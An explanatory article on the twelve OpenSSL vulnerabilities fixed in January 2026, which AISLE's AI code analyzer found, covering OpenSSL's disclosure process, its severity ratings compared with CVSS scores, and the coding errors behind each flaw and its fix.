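# AISLE's AI system and the twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities of January 2026

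## What OpenSSL is and what happened on 27 January 2026

OpenSSL is an open-source library and command-line tool for encryption, digital signatures, certificates and secure network connections. On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project published new versions that fixed twelve security flaws, together with an advisory explaining each one. The maintainers, who run the project and judge vulnerability reports, rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. Each flaw has its own CVE number, a public identifier for one acknowledged vulnerability in released software.

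Researchers at one company, AISLE, had reported all twelve vulnerabilities. Tomáš Mráz (2026), chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, credits four of these researchers by name in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (corrected)*, for reports dated from 11 September 2025 to 8 January 2026. He also credits Hamza, of Metadust, who independently reported the Moderate flaw in October 2025, about a month after AISLE. AISLE (2026) told the press on the day of the release that an AI system had discovered the twelve flaws and that the company's staff had then validated them.

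### What the library does and where it runs

When a browser opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server agree on secret keys, the browser checks that the certificate belongs to the bank, and both sides then encrypt what they send. The protocol for doing this is called TLS. It succeeded SSL, from which OpenSSL takes its name. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:25237* (2026) describes OpenSSL as a toolkit for both protocols and a full general-purpose cryptography library.

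Few programmers write such code themselves. They call OpenSSL's functions instead, so the same lines of code end up in products that have little else in common. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the High flaw, *CVE-2025-15467*, lists versions of Red Hat's Linux and container platforms as affected, along with Siemens building-management software and industrial network equipment. AISLE says in its press release that more than 95% of IT organisations use OpenSSL and that users download it more than 15 million times a year, but names no source for either figure. The download figure probably understates how widely OpenSSL is used, since many sites get their copy bundled with an operating system.

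In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in how OpenSSL handled the "heartbeat" messages that keep a TLS connection open. The flaw let strangers on the internet read sensitive data from a server's memory. According to the tracking site stack.watch, Heartbleed is the only OpenSSL flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The project maintains several lines of OpenSSL versions, called branches, because its users cannot all move to the newest one at once. In January 2026 the public branches were 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, and the fixed versions were 3.0.19, 3.3.6, 3.4.4, 3.5.5 and 3.6.1. Customers who pay for premium support also got fixes for two much older branches, as versions 1.1.1ze and 1.0.2zn. The maintainers did not analyse 3.1 and 3.2, which were already out of support. A flaw in one branch may be absent from another, usually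 because the older branch lacks the feature that contains the mistake. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* shows that the project had added branches 4.0 and 4.1 by November 2026.

### How a report becomes an advisory

OpenSSL published its first security policy a few months after Heartbleed, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Details Internal Handling of Security Issues*. The current wording is newer than the January release, because a revision on 17 June 2026 adjusted the severity levels and clarified which threats count (Mráz, 2026, *Address some of the issues with the security policy*).

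Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported that flaw on 14 December 2025. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, people who find flaws report them privately to an email address read by a Security Response Team. The team consists of people from the OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation, plus volunteers with permission to commit code to the project.

The team first decides whether a problem is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, using a threat model that states which attacks OpenSSL is meant to withstand. The model excludes attacks that need physical access to the hardware, faults that only crash the command-line tool, and cases where an application passes an attacker's data to a function that was not meant to receive it. The maintainers may still fix such problems, but they do not issue CVEs for them. They sometimes issued them before the threat model became part of the policy, so CVE counts from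 different years are not strictly comparable. Mistakes in unreleased code also get no CVE. AISLE counts six such findings, which the maintainers fixed before release.

A confirmed vulnerability gets a severity rating and a CVE number. OpenSSL assigns its own CVE numbers, as CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9076 (GCVE-0-2026-9076)* (2026) shows for a later flaw. The year in a CVE number need not be the year the flaw was published, which is why ten of the January flaws have 2025 numbers and two have 2026 numbers. Someone then writes a fix, and the maintainers apply it to every supported branch that needs it. Igor Ustinov wrote the fix for the High-severity flaw, and AISLE's researchers wrote or co-wrote the fixes for five of the twelve.

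The project keeps the details private until everything is ready. Makers of operating systems usually get the patches two weeks before the release if any flaw is rated Moderate or worse, and the public gets a warning without details of the flaws about a week before. On 20 January, *New OpenSSL Releases* (Mráz, 2026) gave the version numbers, a four-hour release window on 27 January and the highest severity among the flaws, High. The fixes and the advisory came out together on 27 January, in what is known as a coordinated release. This was 44 days after Fort's report. The policy currently aims for no more than a month for a High flaw when the project controls the timing.

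Mráz's first posting of the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026) left out two of the Low-severity flaws, and he sent a corrected version less than half an hour later. A list with only ten entries may be based on the first posting. On 25 February, Mráz (2026) updated the advisory to widen its description of the High-severity flaw, after Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix found that a second kind of message could trigger it.

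### Severity levels and CVSS scores

OpenSSL sorts vulnerabilities into four levels. The table paraphrases the definitions in the current policy.

| Level | Flaws that belong there | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Flaws in common configurations that attackers can probably exploit, for example to steal a server's private keys from afar or to read much of its memory | Private; new release of all supported versions as soon as possible |
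| High | Lower risk than Critical, perhaps because the configuration is less common, only clients are at risk, or exploitation is less likely | Private, for a month at most if possible; new release of all supported versions |
| Moderate | Flaws that only cause denial of service (a crash or exhaustion that stops a program serving its users), flaws in less used protocols, flaws open only to local attackers | Private until the next release, which may collect several |
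| Low | Flaws confined to the command-line tool, denial of service in less common protocols or only on the client side, attacks that need several unlikely conditions | Usually as for Moderate; now and then fixed in public first |

OpenSSL started with three severity levels. It added Critical in 2015 because High had covered too wide a range, as *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) explains. Flaws rated High or Critical have been rare. When a High flaw appeared in 2020, OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) said that the previous one was more than three years earlier and that the last Critical one was in 2016. Ratings can also change before publication. ThreatDown's *OpenSSL bug downgraded in severity, patches now available* describes a flaw that OpenSSL announced as Critical and published a week later as High.

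Most databases and news reports also print a second grade, the CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* gives the High flaw of January 2026 a 9.8, so heise online's *OpenSSL* called it critical. The two grades measure different things. An analyst builds a CVSS base score from a few properties of the flaw: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account or help from the victim, and how much damage a successful attack would do. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where the software runs. It doesn't account for how many programs use the faulty function, so a flaw in a library function that almost nobody calls can score as if everybody called it. OpenSSL gives this as its reason for not using CVSS.

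In 2024, for example, OpenSSL rated one flaw (CVE-2024-9143) Low, while the Linux distributor SUSE scored it 7 and CERT-Bund, the German federal government's emergency response team, scored it 8.1. In heise online's *New OpenSSL vulnerability is dangerous, but very difficult to exploit*, Johannes Segitz of SUSE said that CVSS accounts poorly for the likelihood of an attack, and Mráz said that the project knew of no vulnerable program.

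CVSS scores for the same flaw can also differ. Intruder's *CVE-2025-15467* gives the January flaw 8.8 rather than 9.8, because the two scores differ on whether the victim has to do something, such as open a message. The CVSS score also isn't always much higher than OpenSSL's own rating. The Moderate flaw has a score of 6.1, which CVSS labels medium. One of the ten Low flaws has a score of 5.9, also medium, in GCVE's record.

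One weakness of OpenSSL's ratings is that they depend on what the maintainers believe about thousands of programs that other people wrote. The day after the release, Demi Marie Obenour, a reader of the oss-security mailing list, doubted that the Moderate flaw should be rated so low, since applications might well accept key files from strangers. Mráz (2026) replied that the project considers this "still uncommon enough". Neither offered figures. An administrator who knows that a program accepts such files should take the flaw more seriously than its rating suggests.

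### AISLE

Ondřej Vlček, Jaya Baloo and Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which works from Prague and San Francisco. Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026) gives 2024 as the founding year. The OpenSSL advisory credits Fort, the company's chief scientist, with finding or co-finding eight of the twelve flaws. Petr Šimeček and Tomas Dulka share credit with him on some of those eight, and Luigino Camastra reported the other four.

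In August 2025 AISLE began running its analyzer on OpenSSL. The analyzer is an AI system for finding, checking and repairing flaws in source code. The OpenSSL project published three of the resulting vulnerabilities that year, and the twelve in the January release brought the total to fifteen. AISLE calls these vulnerabilities zero-days, by which it means that the maintainers did not know about them until AISLE reported them, not that attackers had already used them.

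AISLE sells this kind of analysis, so an accepted vulnerability in OpenSSL is excellent advertising for it. Its blog post on the twelve flaws invites readers to see what the system can find in their own code. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). Cohere completed the purchase on 13 November, for a price it did not disclose, and gave AISLE's three founders senior posts, with Vlček heading a new cybersecurity business. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) put AISLE's staff at 50.

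This interest matters more for some facts than for others. OpenSSL, which had nothing to sell, reported the number of flaws, their severity, the dates and the names of the finders. The account of what the AI system did, and how much its human operators added, comes from AISLE. Press coverage adds little to that account. For instance, Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026) follows AISLE's post closely.

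### Memory errors, fuzzing and file formats

Most of the January flaws are memory errors. OpenSSL is written mainly in C, a language that relies on the programmer to make sure that data fits into the memory set aside for it. If a program copies 100 bytes into a 64-byte space, the last 36 overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which is called a buffer overflow. Overflows are most dangerous on the stack, the region where a running function keeps its temporary data, because the stack also holds the address at which the program should continue afterwards. An attacker who can overwrite that address may be able to make the program run code the attacker chooses, which is called remote code execution if the attack works over a network. Modern compilers and operating systems add protections that often reduce such an attack to a crash. Careless writes can also do damage on the heap, the other main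 region, which holds data that a program requests space for as it runs.

Two other errors usually cause crashes. In a NULL pointer dereference, the program tries to use an address that points to nothing. In a type confusion, it treats one type of data as another, for example by reading a number as the address of a piece of text.

Fuzzing is the standard automatic way to look for such errors. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes and other failures. Fuzzing works on OpenSSL. A Google fuzzing project, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, found the 2024 flaw that SUSE and the maintainers disagreed about, as OpenSSL (2024) acknowledged in its advisory.

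Much of the input OpenSSL reads is in ASN.1, the notation and encoding for certificates, keys and signed messages. An ASN.1 structure consists of nested elements, each labelled with its type and length. Whoever made the file wrote those labels, so the program reading it must check them before relying on them. An unchecked length can cause a buffer overflow, and an unchecked type can cause a type confusion. Several of the January flaws result from one of these two omissions.

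Two formats built on ASN.1 matter most here. CMS, the successor to the older PKCS#7, wraps a signed or encrypted message, for example in secure e-mail. It can use authenticated encryption, which also lets the recipient detect any change to the message. PKCS#12 stores a private key and its certificates in a file under a password. CMS messages routinely arrive from strangers, whereas people mostly open their own PKCS#12 files. This is much of the reason the CMS vulnerability was rated High and the PKCS#12 one Moderate.

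## The two stack buffer overflows rated High and Moderate

The High flaw, CVE-2025-15467, is in code that decrypts CMS messages, and the Moderate one, CVE-2025-11187, is in code that opens password-protected PKCS#12 files. In both places, OpenSSL set aside a fixed amount of stack memory and then wrote as many bytes into it as the incoming data specified.

### CVE-2025-15467: an initialization vector of any length

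A CMS message is an ASN.1 structure that contains encrypted text and the information the recipient's program needs to decrypt it, including which cipher the sender used, how to get the key and what settings the cipher requires. One of these settings is the initialization vector (IV). AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* describes it as a non-secret value, different for each message, which ensures that encrypting the same text twice under the same key gives two different results.

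The flaw concerns ciphers that provide authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, which adds a short authentication tag to the encrypted text. The standard for using AES-GCM in CMS recommends a 12-byte IV, as Baudoin (2015) noted in an unrelated OpenSSL bug report, *The CMS encrypt command uses the wrong ASN.1 encoding*. But the IV is stored in an ASN.1 element that can hold any number of bytes, and whoever writes the message chooses the length.

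OpenSSL's function for reading these settings reserved 16 bytes on the stack for the IV, then called a helper function twice. The first call got the IV's length without copying anything, and the second copied the IV. The helper never copies more than the maximum length it is given, but the function set that maximum to 16 only for the first call. The helper returned the IV's full length regardless of the maximum, and the function used that length as the maximum for the second call, which therefore copied the whole IV, however long it was.

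For an ordinary message with a 12-byte IV, the dry run returns 12, the second call copies 12 bytes, and 4 of the 16 reserved bytes stay unused. If the IV is 40 bytes, the dry run returns 40. The function checks only that this number is greater than zero, then passes it on as the new maximum. The second call copies 40 bytes into a space for 16, so the last 24 overwrite whatever is next to it on the stack. The function then copies the same 40 bytes into another structure, and AISLE marks this copy as a second overflow.

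The fix replaced three lines of code with two. In *Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV*, Ustinov (2026) merged the two calls into one, with a real destination and a maximum of 16 bytes, and added a check on the returned length. Given the 40-byte IV, the helper now copies at most 16 bytes but still returns 40, so the function stops with an error because 40 exceeds 16. The 12-byte IV passes as before.

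A recipient's program has to read the IV before it can decrypt anything, and it can't check the authentication tag until it has started to process the message with the right key. The overflow therefore happens before any check that could expose a forgery. Mráz stresses in the advisory that a sender needs no valid key to trigger the flaw. A message that can't be decrypted will still trigger it if a program tries to decrypt that message.

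OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists the flaw in versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.18, 3.3.0 to 3.3.5, 3.4.0 to 3.4.3, 3.5.0 to 3.5.4 and 3.6.0. The two old branches with paid support, 1.0.2 and 1.1.1, do not have it. The maintainers did not analyze 3.1 and 3.2, but the NVD entry lists both as vulnerable and shows that Red Hat issued a fixed package based on 3.2.2. Debian's security tracker shows that Debian added the fix to packages still numbered 3.0.18 and 3.5.4, so an administrator who compares only the main version number with OpenSSL's list would wrongly conclude that these packages are vulnerable.

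Mráz also notes that the faulty CMS code lies outside OpenSSL's FIPS module, a separate component that meets a US government standard for cryptography. Organisations that use the module did not have to replace it, but they still needed the new library to fix the flaw.

### Exposed programs and platform protections

An application is exposed if it uses OpenSSL to process CMS messages from untrusted sources, for example in S/MIME, a format for secure e-mail. Red Hat also gives the example of Kerberos, a system for logging in to an organisation's network, when it runs with the PKINIT extension, which supports logging in with certificates. Most programs that use OpenSSL only for TLS connections never call the CMS functions. Node.js' *OpenSSL Security Advisory Assessment, January 2026* (2026) concludes for this reason that the flaw does not affect Node.js, a widely used platform for running JavaScript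 on servers.

AISLE mentions Microsoft Outlook, Apple Mail and Mozilla Thunderbird as programs that handle CMS messages, which shows how common the format is. It adds that their cryptographic code may differ, so the list is not evidence that any of the three was vulnerable.

Sources disagreed about whether the flaw also affected the older PKCS#7 functions. The advisory warns about programs that parse "CMS or PKCS#7 content", and the day after the release Demi Marie Obenour asked on the oss-security mailing list about a program that reads PKCS#7 data and checks a signature. Mráz replied that the flaw affects only the CMS functions. AISLE agrees, and says that the older decryption function never reaches the faulty code. However, *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL* (Ouzan, 2026), published the same day as Obenour's question, lists that function among those that researchers at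 the security company JFrog had observed to be vulnerable.

The maintainers and the finder are more reliable here, since Ouzan described the list as an initial assessment. The advisory's wording can also be reconciled with Mráz's reply, because the CMS functions can read data in the older format. Debian's copy of the OpenSSL manual page *CMS_EnvelopedData_create* shows that one common kind of CMS message still has a PKCS#7 type label. So a program can receive "PKCS#7 content" and process it with the vulnerable CMS functions. Whether the program is vulnerable depends on which functions it calls, and an administrator usually can't tell that from the kind of file it accepts.

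Three protections make it hard for an attacker to use the overflow to do more than crash the program. The compiler places a random value, called a stack canary, between a function's data and the address where the program should continue when the function ends. An overflow that reaches this address normally changes the canary first, so the program checks the canary before using the address and shuts down if the value is wrong. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which address to write. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data.

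Ouzan reports that JFrog's researchers exploited the flaw to run code, so remote code execution is more than theoretical, but says that someone attacking a real system may have to get past all three protections, probably using a second flaw that leaks memory contents. AISLE's assessment is much the same. Red Hat says that the stack protections in its Linux builds reduce the risk of code execution but leave a crash possible.

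A crash is therefore the expected result on a modern, well-configured system. This can still be serious, because someone who can crash a mail gateway with one message can resend it after every restart.

### Why the rating was High and the scores were 9.8 and 8.8

Mráz explains the Moderate rating in the advisory, but not the High one. The reasoning for the High rating is fairly easy to infer from the definitions. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* gives remote code execution as an example of a Critical flaw only where it is likely "in common situations". Decrypting CMS messages from strangers is much rarer than accepting TLS connections, and the usual protections make code execution hard. But anyone who can deliver a message can trigger the flaw, and the possible damage goes well beyond a crash.

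OpenSSL had learned to use its top severity grade sparingly. The project recalled that when High was still the top grade, advance notice of a High flaw made operations teams around the world stand by to patch at once, only to find that there was no need to hurry. By that standard, High seems right for CVE-2025-15467, because it signaled that administrators should update soon without suggesting another Heartbleed.

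OpenSSL rated the vulnerability "High" in the public CVE record but gave no CVSS score. The scores were added by others. The history kept by OpenCVE (2026), a website that tracks changes to CVE records, shows a score of 9.8 from 28 January and a score of 8.8 from 19 March. The 8.8 is listed in the CVE record as CISA's. Only one of the eight metrics behind the score changed, which was whether a user has to take part.

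Whether a user must act depends on the program. A person usually has to open an encrypted e-mail, but a gateway that decrypts incoming mail does it automatically. CISA's entry looks slightly inconsistent on this point, since it also says attackers could automate exploitation of the flaw. The change moved the flaw's CVSS label from "critical" to "high", the same word OpenSSL had used from the start.

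Both scores assume the greatest possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A different measure, EPSS, uses past data to estimate the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In June 2026, the estimate for CVE-2025-15467 was 2.9%, which is low but higher than for about 87% of all scored vulnerabilities. By then, someone had published demonstration code.

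### The February correction

Mráz's January advisory named only one kind of CMS message, AuthEnvelopedData. Lübbe reported a second kind, EnvelopedData, on 10 February 2026, and Mráz (2026) added it to the description in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*.

The first advisory's narrower wording is understandable. EnvelopedData is the older container for encrypted messages, normally used with ciphers that have no authentication tag, while AuthEnvelopedData exists for authenticated ciphers. When a user complained in 2019 that AES-GCM did not work in EnvelopedData, a developer answered that AES-GCM needs AuthEnvelopedData (Zelenka (2019), in *CMS and GCM*). A legitimate sender would therefore never use AES-GCM in EnvelopedData. But an attacker can send a message that does, and it doesn't have to be usable, because OpenSSL only has to start reading the settings of the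 cipher named in the message.

The January patch almost certainly fixed the flaw for both kinds of message. If it had fixed only AuthEnvelopedData, everyone who installed it would have remained vulnerable for weeks. Ustinov added the length check to the general function that reads settings for authenticated ciphers, not to code specific to one kind of message, and the corrected advisory describes the same unchecked copy for both. Mráz also left the list of fixed versions unchanged in February. Debian's tracker uses the corrected description and still lists only changes from the January versions as the fix.

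People who had installed the January update did not need to do anything after the correction. But anyone who had put off the update because they thought a system was safe if it never accepted AuthEnvelopedData now had a reason to install it.

Later in 2026 the maintainers had to deal with what looks almost like the reverse mistake. Red Hat's *CMS AuthEnvelopedData Processing May Accept Forged Messages* (2026) describes CVE-2026-34182, a separate flaw rated Moderate. OpenSSL accepted AuthEnvelopedData messages that named a cipher without authentication, and it did not properly check the length of the authentication tag. As a result, it could accept forged messages. Ustinov's length check for the IV did not affect this flaw.

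### CVE-2025-11187: a key length read from the file

To protect against tampering, a PKCS#12 file includes a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the password can calculate. When a user opens the file, the program turns the password into a key, uses it to recalculate the MAC, and compares the result with the stored MAC. If the two differ, the password is wrong or someone has changed the file.

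The flaw is in OpenSSL's support for PBMAC1, a newer method of protecting PKCS#12 files in this way. PBMAC1 can use a standard procedure called PBKDF2 to turn the password into a key. PBKDF2 needs the password, a number of repetitions, the key length, and a salt, a random value that makes the same password give different keys in different files. The user types the password, and the other three values come from the file, because the program that opens it has to repeat the calculation used to create it.

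OpenSSL reserved 64 bytes on the stack for the key, which is enough for the longest hash output it supports, and so for any key that a normal file should need. But it read the key length from the file without checking that it was at most 64. If the file specifies a 200-byte key, PBKDF2 produces 200 bytes, and the last 136 go past the end of the buffer. The file can stay small because it contains only the number 200, not the 200 bytes.

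The same code did not check the salt's type. The format allows more than one type, but OpenSSL treated every salt as a plain string of bytes. With another type, the program could use an invalid address or a NULL pointer and crash. This is a type confusion rather than an overflow, but the maintainers treated the two mistakes as one vulnerability and fixed them together. Mráz (2026), in *Validate salt and keylength in PBMAC1*, made OpenSSL reject any file whose key length is missing, not a positive number or greater than 64, or whose salt has the wrong type.

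Only the 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 branches have the flaw, because earlier ones do not support PBMAC1 in PKCS#12 files. As with the CMS flaw, the FIPS module is unaffected.

### Why a stack overflow was only Moderate

Mráz says in the advisory that the PKCS#12 overflow could enable code execution, depending on the platform's protections. The possible damage is close to that of the CMS flaw, but the maintainers rated it lower because people mostly open their own PKCS#12 files, so an attacker would first have to get a program or its user to open a malicious key file.

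Red Hat's *CVE-2025-11187* follows the same reasoning and advises against processing PKCS#12 files from untrusted sources. Its CVSS score of 6.1 is based on a local attack, carried out through a file on the victim's machine rather than directly over the network. The score is also based on the attacker already having some access to the system and needing a user to take part.

Part of the gap between 6.1 and 9.8 also comes from Red Hat's different assumptions about damage. Red Hat assumes a low impact on confidentiality and integrity for the PKCS#12 flaw and a high impact on both for the CMS flaw, although Mráz describes possible code execution for both flaws.

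Obenour objected on the mailing list that people do hand over private keys, for convenience. The careful way to get a certificate onto someone else's server is to generate the key there, download a signing request, have a certificate authority sign it and upload the result. It can be easier to make the key and certificate on one's own computer and upload both in one file. A hosting service that allows this opens PKCS#12 files from anyone with an account.

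Obenour added that programmers may rely on the file format's own protection to make an untrusted file safe. That protection doesn't help here, because the overflow happens while OpenSSL is calculating the key for the MAC, before it can check the MAC. An attacker who makes the file can also choose its password and provide a valid MAC, so a valid MAC doesn't show that the file's author is honest.

Mráz kept the rating all the same. For a hosting service that accepts uploaded key files, though, Obenour clearly had the better argument.

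### The two mistakes side by side

| | CVE-2025-15467 | CVE-2025-11187 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | CMS message, AuthEnvelopedData or EnvelopedData | PKCS#12 file that uses PBMAC1 |
| Unchecked length | Length of the initialization vector | Length of the key to derive |
| Space on the stack | 16 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Bytes written | Copied from the message | Calculated from the password and salt |
| Supported branches affected | 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 |
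| OpenSSL's rating | High | Moderate |
| CVSS score | 9.8, later also 8.8 | 6.1 |

In both cases, the input supplied the length that determined how much OpenSSL wrote, and checking that length once against the buffer size would have prevented the overflow. The CMS code contained the right limit but applied it to the call that copied nothing, while the PKCS#12 code had no limit. Both buffers were large enough for normal input, so users exchanging ordinary messages or opening ordinary key files would never have noticed either mistake.

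The ratings differ because of who normally writes the input, which varies from one program to another. The High flaw did not affect Node.js, but the Moderate one affected every supported version from 22 onwards. Version 20 was not affected because it was built on OpenSSL 3.0, which lacks PBMAC1. The Node.js developers reasoned, as Mráz had, that such files usually come from trusted local sources, so they put the fix into their regular releases instead of a special security release.

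## The ten low-severity flaws

OpenSSL rated the other ten flaws in the January release as Low severity. Five can only crash a program, two can damage its memory, two leave part of a file or message unprotected, and one can use up a machine's memory.

| CVE | Component | Fault | Worst outcome | Condition needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-69420 | Verification of timestamp responses | Reads a value without checking its type | Crash | Program verifies a malformed timestamp response |
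| CVE-2026-22795 | Reading of PKCS#12 files | Reads a value without checking its type | Crash | Program opens a malformed file |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Verification of PKCS#7 signatures | Reads a value without checking its type | Crash | Program verifies malformed signed data |
| CVE-2025-69421 | Decryption of PKCS#12 files | Uses a pointer that can be NULL | Crash | Program opens a malformed file |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Cipher lookup on QUIC connections | Uses a NULL pointer if the cipher is unknown | Crash | Program looks up the ciphers that the other side offers |
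| CVE-2025-69419 | Conversion of names in PKCS#12 files | Writes a zero byte just before a heap buffer | Memory corruption | Program reads the name with one particular function |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering output filter | Writes past the end of a heap buffer | Memory corruption, typically a crash | Program sends long data without line breaks through the filter, and the next stage accepts only part of it |
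| CVE-2025-15469 | `openssl dgst` command | Ignores everything after the first 16 MB | Undetected changes to the rest of the file | User both signs and verifies a larger file with this command |
| CVE-2025-69418 | Low-level functions for OCB encryption | Skips the last 1 to 15 bytes | Those bytes stay readable and open to undetected changes | Program calls these functions directly on a machine with hardware acceleration |
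| CVE-2025-66199 | TLS certificate compression | Reserves memory without checking the configured limit | Exhausted memory | Both sides use compression, and the attacker sends a certificate |

OpenSSL lists three of these flaws (CVE-2025-68160, CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22796) as affecting every branch the maintainers analysed, down to 1.0.2. The `dgst` flaw affects only 3.5 and 3.6. In nine cases the faulty code is outside the FIPS module, and the tenth flaw concerns OCB, an encryption mode that is not FIPS-approved.

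### Crashes from unchecked types and pointers

An ASN.1 value can be a number, text, a sequence of further values or one of several other types. Where the type can vary, OpenSSL stores the value in a structure called ASN1_TYPE, which consists of a label giving the type and a union holding the value. A union in C is memory that can hold any one of several kinds of data. OpenSSL stores a true-or-false value directly in the union as a small number. Text does not fit, so OpenSSL stores it elsewhere and puts only its address in the union.

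The union can therefore contain either a number or an address, and only the label shows which. Code has to check the label before every use of the union, as the developers of BoringSSL (2026) point out. BoringSSL is a library Google built from a copy of OpenSSL.

Three of the ten flaws come from code that skipped this check. Suppose the code expects text, but an attacker's file has the value "true" in that place, which ASN.1 encodes as the byte 255. OpenSSL puts 255 into the union. The code then treats 255 as the address of the text and tries to read from that address. Operating systems normally leave the lowest addresses empty so that such mistakes fail at once, and the program crashes.

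CVE-2025-69420 is in the code that verifies timestamp responses, which are signed statements from a timestamping service that a document existed at a certain time. One attribute of a response identifies the certificate the service used to sign it, and OpenSSL read this attribute as an ASN.1 sequence without checking that it was one. The CVE covers two functions with this mistake, one for each version of the attribute. Mráz writes in the advisory that the flaw is rated Low because few people use the timestamp protocol and the worst outcome is a crash.

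CVE-2026-22796 is the same mistake in the code that verifies signatures on PKCS#7 data. The signer includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the content, and the recipient's program compares it with a hash it calculates itself. OpenSSL never checked that the signer's hash was a plain string of bytes, as it should be. Here too the result is only a crash. Mráz adds that the PKCS#7 functions are a legacy interface and that applications should use the CMS functions instead. That's sensible advice, but it doesn't show how many old programs still use PKCS#7. Anyone who had already followed it was exposed to the High-severity flaw, which affected only the CMS functions.

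The remaining type confusion, CVE-2026-22795, is in the code that reads PKCS#12 files. The wrong address always lies between 0 and 255, as in the example above, so Mráz expects a reliable crash on most modern operating systems and nothing worse. As with the Moderate flaw, he also argues that people rarely open PKCS#12 files from strangers.

A program that reads from a wrong address may crash, or it may read someone else's data and pass it on, which can do more harm. Demi Marie Obenour raised the second possibility for the timestamp and PKCS#7 flaws on the oss-security mailing list. Mráz replied that the project does not think an attacker could use either flaw to leak data.

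BoringSSL still uses the ASN1_TYPE structure. After the advisory came out, its developers checked every use of it in their library and found no type confusion. They note that the structure is part of OpenSSL's public interface and embedded in many parts of the library. That makes it hard for OpenSSL to replace, and a developer could forget to check the type each time they add a new use.

A malformed PKCS#12 file can also crash a program through CVE-2025-69421, a simpler mistake. The function that decrypts the file's contents receives the address of the encrypted data. In a malformed file this address can be NULL, and the function used it without checking that it was valid. Mráz rules out code execution and memory disclosure. The only reason he states for the rating is that an attacker has to get a malformed file to the program. But the High flaw also needs only a malformed message, so the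 rating must also reflect that this flaw, unlike the High one, can only crash the program.

CISA's assessment is dated the day after the release, according to GCVE's record. CISA listed no known exploitation, rated the technical impact as partial, and judged that the attack could be automated. Automation makes sense against a service that opens uploaded key files by itself, but much less against a person opening a file on a laptop.

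Of the ten flaws, only CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22795 affect Node.js. Developers can configure a Node.js TLS connection with a PKCS#12 file, and the function that opens the file runs the code containing both flaws. Every supported version of Node.js was vulnerable, including version 20, which does not have the Moderate flaw.

CVE-2025-15468 is the only one of the five crashes that an attacker can cause just by connecting, without a malformed file or signed data. It concerns QUIC, a newer network protocol with TLS 1.3 built in, which OpenSSL has supported since version 3.2. When a client connects, its first message lists the ciphers it can use, each identified by a number. Some server programs inspect this list before answering and call SSL_CIPHER_find() to look up a cipher by its number. If the connection used QUIC and the number matched no cipher in OpenSSL, the function used a NULL pointer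 and the program crashed.

A client can put any number in its list, so a stranger could crash such a server every time it restarted. Mráz rated the flaw Low because the worst outcome is denial of service and because few QUIC applications call this function, though he gives no figures. Node.js never calls the function.

### Writes outside a heap buffer

CVE-2025-69419 is a mistake in how OpenSSL converts "friendly names" stored in PKCS#12 files from UTF-16 to UTF-8. A file can give a key or certificate such a name so that people can tell them apart. UTF-16 uses two bytes for most characters, while UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and two or three for many other characters.

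OpenSSL goes through the name twice. The first time, it counts the bytes the UTF-8 version needs, then reserves that much memory on the heap. The second time, it writes the characters, calling a helper function for each one. OpenSSL should have passed the helper the number of bytes left for its output, but it passed the number of bytes left to read in the original name.

A name consisting of a single euro sign, for example, is two bytes long in UTF-16 and three in UTF-8. On the first pass, OpenSSL counts three bytes and reserves four, because text in C ends with an extra zero byte. On the second pass, it gives the helper function a capacity of two, because two bytes of the original are left to read. The character needs three, so the helper writes nothing and returns −1 to signal an error. OpenSSL treats the −1 as the number of bytes written and adds it to the length so far, which is 0. It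 then writes the final zero byte at position −1, just before the buffer.

A longer name usually doesn't cause this kind of damage. If ten English letters come before the euro sign, the length is 10 when the error occurs and 9 afterwards, so the zero byte lands inside the buffer and only cuts off the end of the name.

Pocs (2025), in *File openssl-CVE-2025-69419.patch of Package openssl-3*, made the conversion stop with an error when the helper returns a negative number, and added the same check to another function that had ignored the helper's errors. The patch leaves the wrong capacity in place, so a name consisting of one euro sign now makes the conversion fail, even in a legitimate file, but OpenSSL no longer writes outside its buffer.

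Only programs that call PKCS12_get_friendlyname() are exposed. The more general function, PKCS12_parse(), reads names differently and avoids the mistake, so Node.js, which uses PKCS12_parse(), is unaffected. Mráz rated the flaw Low because the attacker has to supply a file and can use it only to write a single zero byte in one fixed place.

Obenour objected that attackers had exploited one-byte writes before, and linked to Google Project Zero's account of a 2016 attack on Chrome OS. Mráz answered that the OpenSSL flaw is much more constrained. He seems to be right, because the attacker chooses neither the byte's value nor its position relative to the buffer. On an ordinary 64-bit Linux PC with the standard GNU memory allocator, the byte before a heap buffer is the top byte of a stored size. That byte is almost always zero already, so the write would change nothing. Other allocators arrange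 memory differently, and Mráz says only that the corruption "can have various consequences", including a crash.

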